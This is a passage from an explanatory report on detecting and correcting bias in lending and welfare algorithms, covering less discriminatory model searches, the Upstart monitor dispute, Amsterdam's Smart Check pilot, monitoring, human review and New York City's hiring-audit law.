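The first part is the average error ℓ over *n* past cases, and the second is the gap between the two groups' average scores, multiplied by a number λ that the developer chooses. Suppose one model has an error of 0.100 and a gap of 0.14, and another has an error of 0.103 and a gap of 0.08. If λ is zero, the first model has the lower total. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.114 and 0.111, so the second model's is lower. The totals are equal when λ is 0.05. Choosing λ means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, and a developer shouldn't make that decision alone.

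In *adversarial debiasing*, the penalty comes from a second model trained to detect group differences in the first model's results. The first model learns to predict repayment while minimizing the differences the second can detect. This can remove combinations of inputs that drop-one analysis misses, but the result is harder to explain.

Finally, the lender can keep the model and change how it uses the scores. In the earlier example with three score bands, approving applicants with medium scores as well as those with high scores removed the gap. Lowering the threshold usually leads to more defaults. Lowering it for B alone can close a gap more precisely.

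### Where the law limits these methods

Separate thresholds carry the greatest legal risk, because they will usually amount to direct discrimination. American law also generally forbids lenders from using race or sex as an input, even to correct an error. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an American online lender, found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men less profitable than loans to women. Adding race and gender to the risk model would have corrected its errors but broken fair lending law. It would presumably also have raised interest rates for Black borrowers, so in this case the ban protected them.

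Reweighting and fairness penalties need group data during training, but the finished model can run without knowing a customer's group. Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough to make these methods legal. One lender's lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry don't think they can factor demographics directly into building a model. The researchers reject this reading of the law. Several firms they interviewed were comfortable with a compromise in which developers train many models without group data and use the data only to choose among them.

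The permission in Article 4a of the EU AI Act to use sensitive data concerns only data protection, so a firm still has to check whether the correction itself treats anyone worse because of their group.

### Choosing a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is another version of a system that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The American credit regulator no longer requires lenders to adopt one, a change that the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) challenges in court. The idea still matters under American housing law and in British and European proportionality tests.

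The hard part is deciding what "about as well" means. Suppose a lender's current model has an AUC of 0.780, meaning that it ranks a borrower who repaid above one who defaulted in 780 of every 1,000 random pairs. Its approval ratio is 0.78, and a search produces two candidates:

| Model | AUC | Relative loss of AUC | Approval ratio | Within 2% (at least 0.764) | Within 3% (at least 0.757) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
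| Current | 0.780 | – | 0.78 | – | – |
| Candidate X | 0.776 | 0.5% | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate Y | 0.762 | 2.3% | 0.90 | No | Yes |

If the lender approves 60% of group A under every model, out of every 1,000 applicants from B it approves 468 with the current model, 516 with X and 540 with Y. X achieves two-thirds of Y's improvement with less than a quarter of its loss in accuracy. A lender with a 2% tolerance would choose X. One with a 3% tolerance could choose either, and would have to decide whether Y's 24 extra approvals are worth getting 14 more pairs wrong in every thousand.

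The percentages are less objective than they look because they depend on the baseline. Guessing scores 0.5, so only 0.280 of the current model's AUC reflects skill. Y's AUC is 0.018 lower, which is a loss of 2.3% of the AUC but 6.4% of the skill. AUC also counts pairs of borrowers far from the threshold, where reordering them would not change any decision. The lender should therefore also compare the loans that each model would approve and the losses it expects on them.

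### What American lenders do

In their 35 interviews, Black and colleagues found that the majority relied on drop-one analysis, but a few firms trained thousands of candidate models with different designs and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. One engineer whose firm had adopted an adversarial method called it "way more impactful than the old drop-one analysis".

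Other firms argued over tiny losses in model performance. According to one outside adviser, modellers would insist that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it, and asked why the same loss was unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. Firms can therefore tolerate losses of that size, though the comparison isn't exact because they do so partly to avoid the cost of retraining.

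Keeping developers away from fairness data also slows repairs. One firm gives its developers a tool that reports bias without revealing anyone's race. The firm limits how often they can use it, because a developer who ran it 150 times could in effect tune the model by race. Other firms now let developers test for disparities themselves, but only after they have finished the most accurate model.

Even when a search succeeds, the fair lending team can only advise. Executives may decide that the alternative is not worth the cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. A former regulator said that several companies allowed no loss of model performance at all. One engineer said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search to satisfy the regulator, not necessarily a better model. The sample left out smaller lenders and was not representative, so the interviews don't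 show how common each practice is.

### How far a search can go

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that when two groups repay at different rates, narrowing the gap in their approval rates has to make a model worse only if the model is already extremely accurate. Lenders sometimes argue that it always does. The paper measures a model's usefulness as the share of good risks it approves minus the share of bad risks it approves, with the second share weighted by how costly bad loans are.

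In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 applicants in A and 600 of 1,000 in B are good risks. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, leaving a 20-point gap in approval rates. It could close the gap by refusing 200 good risks in A. It would then approve 1,200 of the 1,400 good risks and no bad ones, for a score of 0.86 (the share of good risks approved minus the share of bad risks approved). The lender's actual model approves 90% of good risks and 20% of bad ones, so it scores 0.70 if the two shares have equal weight, and less if bad loans are costlier. In principle, then, a model with no gap could be just as useful as the lender's. The researchers warn that such a model may be hard to find, or may not be available at all, because no real developer knows in advance who will repay.

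They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close. To test a simple search on ordinary data, they retrained models up to 100 times and kept the one with the smallest gap. On American data used to predict income, this cut the gap by 4.5 percentage points for a decision tree, 1.7 for logistic regression and 1.0 for a random forest. The random forest also became slightly more useful, but logistic regression became less useful. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

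Critics object that such a search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when the expected benefit of one more model is smaller than its cost. If each model costs $500 to train and the lender values a one-point cut in the gap at $50,000, the lender should stop once another model is expected to narrow the gap by less than 0.01 points. In the paper's tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten.

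A more directed search can make better use of the developer's time. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) sets hard limits on a model's error rates and then minimises the gap between groups within those limits. Its tests on consumer finance data suggest that lenders can create unnecessary disparities without noticing. If no such search helps, the problem may be in the target or the data.

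Customers who sue have a harder task. They must show that an alternative algorithm exists and would reduce the disparity, as *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) explains. The straightforward ways to find one require the trained model or much of its training data, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), and usually only the firm has these.

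### The Upstart dispute

The most detailed public argument about tolerances involved Upstart. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, raised concerns about the company's use of educational data. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, found no evidence that individual inputs were close proxies for race or sex, but it could not test combinations of inputs that form inside the model. Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90, the level at which the monitor required a search for alternative models. It judged the alternatives by an error score on which lower is better. It tested the current model on five parts of the data and calculated that the average score was uncertain by about 10 points either way (one standard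 error). Relman Colfax argued that Upstart had accepted that much uncertainty by using the model, so an alternative that scored up to 10 points worse would probably serve its business just as well.

Two alternatives stood out:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for Upstart's lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

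Model 4 would have raised every group's approval ratio to at least 0.90, but its error was outside the range. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 if Upstart had not updated its model before the analysis was finished.

Upstart rejected the 10-point range and preferred to compare two models on the same loans, so that an unusually difficult batch would affect both. It also said its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically real and still too small to matter. In one test, an alternative was 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the period used for development, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The smaller gap is weak evidence because the monitor had used some of the later loans to choose the alternative's inputs.

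Upstart and Relman Colfax never resolved the disagreement. Relman Colfax reported in 2024 that Upstart had adopted nearly all its other recommendations, and warned that elaborate testing could become "window-dressing" if lenders reject any alternative that performs even slightly worse.

Upstart had the better method for testing whether one model is more accurate than another. The monitor was right to ask whether the difference matters, but its range does not measure this. With more test data the range would shrink, and Model 2 could fail even though its effect on profits was the same. A lender would do better to set a limit on the loss, in money, before it sees the candidate models, and to make that limit consistent with the losses it accepts elsewhere. By that standard, the 3.6% fall in expected profit was a serious point in Upstart's favour, although the estimate assumed that the current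 model's predictions were correct and ignored the good customers that model had refused.

Some of the lenders' staff in Black's study wanted regulators to set a limit, which would spare firms this argument. But several experts interviewed for American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* thought lenders would game the limit.

### Accuracy, other groups and excessive lending

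Relman Colfax accepts that fairer models often perform slightly worse. This is partly because developers optimised the original model for the same measure they use to judge its replacement. The random forest in Laufer's experiment improved in both fairness and performance, so a trade-off is not inevitable. A loss of accuracy also matters less when the model is predicting the wrong target, as it was in the hospital study.

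Correcting a gap for one group can create one for another. Staff at American lenders told Black and colleagues that it is hard to reduce disparities for every protected group at once. The Upstart monitor addressed this by rejecting any alternative that created a significant new disparity for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted another group's risk much less accurately.

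A lender should check each group's approval rate as well as the ratio, because refusing more of group A also raises the ratio. In the search example, cutting A's approval rate from 60% to 52% would raise the ratio from 0.78 to 0.90 without any extra loans for group B.

A corrected model may lend to people who cannot repay, which is the objection that concerns customers most. The monitor found that Model 2 identified future defaulters as well as the original Upstart model did. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay, and the monitor counted this trade-off against it.

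Other lenders can make a similar check by listing the applicants whose decisions would change and estimating how many of them would default. Suppose candidate X gives loans to 48 more people in B. If 10% of them default, about five take on a debt they can't repay and 43 get a loan they can repay. If 40% default, about 19 can't repay and 29 can, and the lender should consider offering smaller loans instead. These estimates are uncertain because the lender has little experience of people it used to refuse, so it has good reason to introduce the change gradually.

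### Testing again after each change

After any correction, the firm has to repeat all its tests, including those for channels, accessibility and explanations. A new model may need a different threshold and will often produce different reasons for refusal. Repairs outside the model can also create new barriers. For example, if a bank helps customers who cannot blink by replacing a blink check with one that asks them to follow a dot on the screen, the new check will exclude people who cannot see the dot.

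The retest needs fresh data because the best-scoring model in a large search usually looks better than it is. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 14 points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of two points. On average, the best-scoring model will show a gap of about nine points by chance alone. Laufer and colleagues avoided this by training models on one part of the data, choosing between them on a second and measuring the result on a third.

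Correcting a system does not by itself help people the old version refused. The firm can run their applications through the new version and invite those it would now approve to apply again.

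## Why tests before launch are not enough, and how to check a system in live use

Amsterdam tested its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, for bias, corrected it and tested it again before using it on real applicants. The corrected model looked fair on stored data, but in live use in 2023 it wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of its original bias. The city gave its code, documents and results by group to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, so outsiders can follow each stage.

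### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam city staff read every new welfare application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over choosing whom to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and save €2.4 million a year.

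The developers used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that staff could inspect to see how it worked, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

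Whether the first model was biased depended on the measure, as the figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
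| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But this measure ignores how many people in each group needed no investigation, which was about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 53% of the Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's standard, but a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch one.

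To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Among people who had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among people who had not. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups nearly disappeared. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for that. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

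In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council had already persuaded the developers to use fewer variables and drop age. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the council's input valuable.

#### The live pilot

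The pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

Lighthouse Reports has a partial explanation for the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A model trained on those cases will predict too many problems among ordinary applicants, and the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold for flagging. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

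Some of the reversal could be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 24.4%. That gap of 4.4 percentage points would be just above the margin of error of 4.1. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the gap would be 2.2 points, within the margin of 3.1. A pilot of this size was large enough to refute the claim that the model investigated fewer people, but too small to measure a moderate difference between men and women with much confidence.

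#### The city's view

The city argued in *Researchworthiness*, its entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, that the model treated almost all groups more equally than caseworkers did. It also stressed that the model only gave advice. One employee checked each flag, another investigated, and a third, from a different department, made the decision. Some people the model wrongly flagged may therefore never have faced a full investigation.

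Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

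The city went back to caseworkers, though its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because the city had measured the caseworkers' bias but did not correct it. Stopping the model was still reasonable, since it had brought no benefit to justify its risks.

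### What a test on stored data cannot detect

Smart Check learned only from people the city had already investigated, just as a lender's repayment records cover only the people it approved. People who were entitled to welfare but never applied were missing from its data. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find them.

Populations also change between test and launch, even within one city and one product. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of the rest. In a test where half of the applications deserve investigation, 70% of the flags are right. If only 7% deserve it in live use, the model flags nearly a third of applications and 85% of its flags are wrong, although its two error rates have not changed.

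Staff behave differently once they see a score. They may accept it to save time, or look harder for faults in some applicants' files because the score has already made them doubtful. Stored data record what staff did without the score.

Finally, testing a model on stored cases does not harm the applicants. When the model wrongly flagged an old application, nobody opened the applicant's bank statements. In live use, a flag can delay a payment that an applicant needs for rent, and she may withdraw her claim rather than face an investigator.

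Tests on stored data are still necessary. They cost little, and developers can repeat them on the same cases for a hundred versions of a model, which no live trial allows. In Amsterdam, the first test exposed a strong bias against migrants before it affected any applicants. Only models that pass on stored data should reach the public, and they should still be introduced cautiously.

### Running silently, then on a few customers

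The safest first step is a silent run, in which the new system scores live applications while the old process still makes every decision. The firm learns whether the data feeds work, who is applying now and where the two processes disagree.

The cases where the new system and the old process disagree deserve the most attention. Suppose that, in 2,000 applications, the new system would approve 120 people the old process refuses and refuse 80 people the old process approves. Approvals would rise by 40 overall. But if 90 of the new approvals and 20 of the new refusals are in group A, and the rest are in group B, then group A gets 70 more loans and group B gets 30 fewer. Staff can review those 200 files before the new system's decisions affect any applicants.

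A silent run of the reweighted model on applications from early 2023 could have revealed Amsterdam's reversed bias without harming applicants, provided that investigators checked a random sample of cases from each group. The run could not have shown how staff or applicants would react to the scores, because neither would have seen them.

The next step is a limited pilot, in which the system affects real decisions for a small share of customers. The firm should assign applications at random to the new system or the old process, so that both handle the same kinds of people in the same months. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam's pilot did not allow this comparison because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The Pulitzer Center, however, says that a human reviewed the same applications.

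#### Stopping rules

Before the pilot starts, the firm should write down what would make it stop. Otherwise the people who built the system will decide under pressure, after they have seen the results, and will usually find a reason to continue. A lender's rules might read:

- Pause at once if the system causes serious harm to one customer, such as the loss of a home, until someone has found the cause.
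- Pause if the approval gap between two groups is more than five points wider under the new system than under the old process, and chance is an unlikely explanation.
- Pause if customers wait more than five working days for a person to review a refusal.
- End the pilot after six months unless the board has approved the results.

Unlike the first rule, the second relies on a statistical test, so a lender that keeps checking will eventually see a gap by chance. If it tests the accumulating results ten times at the usual 5% level, a fair system has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. Using a level of about 1% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%.

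The firm should also decide in advance who takes over if the system stops, and what it will do for customers the system has already refused. It should test the fallback for fairness too, because stopping the system may otherwise only replace one bias with another.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

British financial firms can get help with this stage from their regulator, the FCA. It proposed its AI Live Testing scheme in April 2025 and received 67 responses. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) records firms' doubts about when a system is ready. Some asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is needed, and whether a system has to match a human or do much better. Others asked whether a model would work with real customers or only in the laboratory.

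The scheme takes firms that have a working prototype and plan to launch soon. The FCA has a separate "Supercharged Sandbox" for firms that are still experimenting (FCA, 2025). Each firm first explores its case with the regulator and Advai, an AI testing specialist. They then check the firm's testing plan, and finally test the system and share the evaluation. In *AI Live Testing*, Towers (2026) stresses that the FCA looks at the whole system in its context, including human involvement and the controls on inputs and outputs. A performance test of the model alone would not cover all of this.

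Seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, joined the first group in October 2025. The FCA (2026) then chose eight more, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, and they began testing in April. Their uses include credit score insights for consumers, identity checks and payments by AI agents. Testing finishes at the end of 2026, and the FCA will publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

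Until the evaluation appears, outsiders can judge the scheme's design better than its results, although the FCA drew on the scheme for its October 2026 paper. The scheme is also limited because firms volunteer, and a firm that asks its regulator to examine its AI is probably more careful than one that doesn't.

### Monitoring: how long it takes to notice a problem

After a full launch, the firm has to keep comparing outcomes by group and by channel. For small groups this is slow. Suppose a lender used to approve 70% of applicants in group B and the rate falls to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% level, the lender needs this many applicants both before and after the change:

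*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.70 and *p*₂ = 0.65, the answer is about 1,370. The calculation is the same if the lender compares two groups in the same period. If 200 members of B apply each month, it takes seven months to collect enough applications after the change:

| Approval rate falls from 70% to | Applicants needed in each period | Time at 200 a month |
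|---|---|---|
| 60% | 350 | Under 2 months |
| 65% | 1,370 | 7 months |
| 68% | 8,400 | 3½ years |

In those seven months the lender would refuse about 70 members of B whom it would previously have approved, and it would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the change. If B's applicants were split equally between four channels, checking each channel separately would take more than two years.

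If the lender has a long history and so already knows the old rate of 70% very precisely, it needs only about 680 new applicants, or three and a half months. It can also compare average scores, which contain more information than a yes or no. If the whole spread of scores moves down and is roughly bell-shaped, the lender needs about 810 applicants in each period to detect a shift that lowers approvals by five points. That takes four months instead of seven, but comparing scores misses changes outside the model, such as a stricter identity check.

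#### What to watch in the meantime

Some warning signs appear within days. The lender can submit the same set of invented applications every week, including matched pairs that differ in one feature, and investigate any result that changes. This test doesn't need real customers or records of which group they belong to. Firms told the FCA that suppliers update large models continuously without users noticing, so the test is particularly useful for a bought-in model.

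The lender should also monitor the model's inputs for *data drift*, which happens when live data come to differ from the training data. For instance, a sudden rise in missing job titles among telephone applicants may mean that a new form has stopped working. The lender should count abandoned applications, failed identity checks and referrals to staff too, since these can change sharply well before the approval rate does.

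In a group with 20 applicants a month, the five-point fall would take almost six years to detect, so someone should read a sample of the group's refused applications each month.

### Complaints and reversed decisions

Complaints arrive early and often describe the fault, but they come from people who know how to complain, so the lender should also check some refusals that nobody contested.

Complaints can make it look as if a lender makes more mistakes with one group when it actually makes more with another. In the earlier example, successful complaints reversed 5% of the lender's refusals in group A and 2% in B. Suppose its staff then re-examine 200 randomly chosen uncontested refusals from each group and find 10 errors in A (5%) and 24 in B (12%). This shows that the lender had been making more mistakes with B, which the complaints missed because members of B had been accepting them.

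Complaints may fall because the system was repaired or because a change to the website hid the complaints page. The lender can use the random sample to tell which happened and to list the customers it owes a new decision.

### Does human review correct a biased system?

Many organisations rely on staff to catch what the tests miss. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this safeguard on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

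The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, earning more if they chose well. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality or a "fair" AI that did not. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

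The warning did not change how often participants followed the advice, and they were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women over comparable men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not remove their existing nationality bias.

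Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not simply following its advice. A reviewer can therefore reject much of the AI's advice and still pass on its bias, depending on which advice she rejects. Participants' own preferences affected their choices to the same extent with or without AI.

The experiment has limits. Participants earned only a few euros and never met an applicant. The "fair" AI was fair only in that it lacked two inputs, and it still used income and education, which could be proxies for both. But real reviewers usually have less time and no warning that the system may discriminate, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

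In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right.

Human review does sometimes work. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected mistaken advice from an algorithm. But the article also reports an original experiment in which people did not learn to ignore bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. It calls for the law to require tests of oversight. The EU's data protection supervisor also warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, and should not serve to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025).

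A firm can test its reviewers by planting mistakes. Suppose it uses invented applicants to add 100 wrong refusals to their normal work, 50 in group A and 50 in group B. If staff correct 30 in A and 20 in B, they are missing half of the errors and probably widening the gap between the groups. The firm should also plant correct refusals, as it would when testing explanations on customers. The override rate alone is a poor measure of review, because staff who change 2% of decisions may have an excellent model or may not be reading the files.

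### Who answers for what, and who can stop the system

Some firms told the FCA that they struggle to say who is responsible for a model once it is in use. Senior managers, who are personally accountable to the regulator, are unsure what counts as the "reasonable steps" they must take. Suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose how their models work, what the known biases are or how often the models err.

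A workable division gives each task to a named person, and the power to stop the system to more than one of them:

| Who | Answers for | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The fairness policy, the limits on gaps and the budget for checks | Yes, and it approves a restart after serious harm |
| Business owner, such as the head of lending | What customers receive, the threshold, staffing and the fallback | Yes, at any time |
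| Model builders | The data, the records of each version and prompt reports of faults | They can switch back to an earlier version, but not approve their own repair |
| Independent checkers | The tests by group and channel, and reporting them unaltered | Yes, without the business owner's consent |
| Supplier | Error rates by group, known weaknesses and notice of every update | It must restore an earlier version when the customer asks |

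The business owner should carry the main responsibility because she controls the whole process and benefits from it. A bank that buys a score still chooses the threshold and sends the refusal, so it needs a contract that lets it test each new version before using it on customers. If the supplier won't agree to this, the bank can choose not to use the model for decisions that could cause serious harm.

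In Amsterdam, oversight worked when an elected official overruled the pilot's manager, who wanted to continue. Oversight was weaker earlier, because the city spent years developing the project and told its elected council about it only in the month the pilot was due to start. The people who stood to lose most had no power to stop the project.

### Outside audit, and how an audit duty can fail

Even independent checkers inside a firm depend on it for their jobs, while outsiders rarely have the data. Amsterdam solved this by running Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own computers and returning only totals. These covered eight demographic comparisons and the model before and after reweighting. This kept personal records private and uncovered the bias against parents, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own results. A regulator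 could use the same method if it also had the power to inspect the underlying records.

Firms seldom test for bias voluntarily. American lenders told Black and colleagues that supervision was their main reason for testing, so it matters how a legal duty to audit works in practice. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has forbidden employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a recent independent bias audit and has required them to publish a summary of the results.

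For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, student investigators searched for the audits of 391 employers and found only 18. The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer first decides for itself whether its tool plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply has nothing to publish, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that uses no AI or one that ignores the law.

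In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the audit also criticised the agency's inconsistent handling of complaints and weak reviews of bias audits.

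Even with full compliance, the audits would compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law also sets no limit on the disparity, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but it will still find breaches hard to spot when employers don't disclose that they use AI. The Comptroller described this problem in a newsletter reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). Better complaint handling won't help job applicants who never learn that software screened them.
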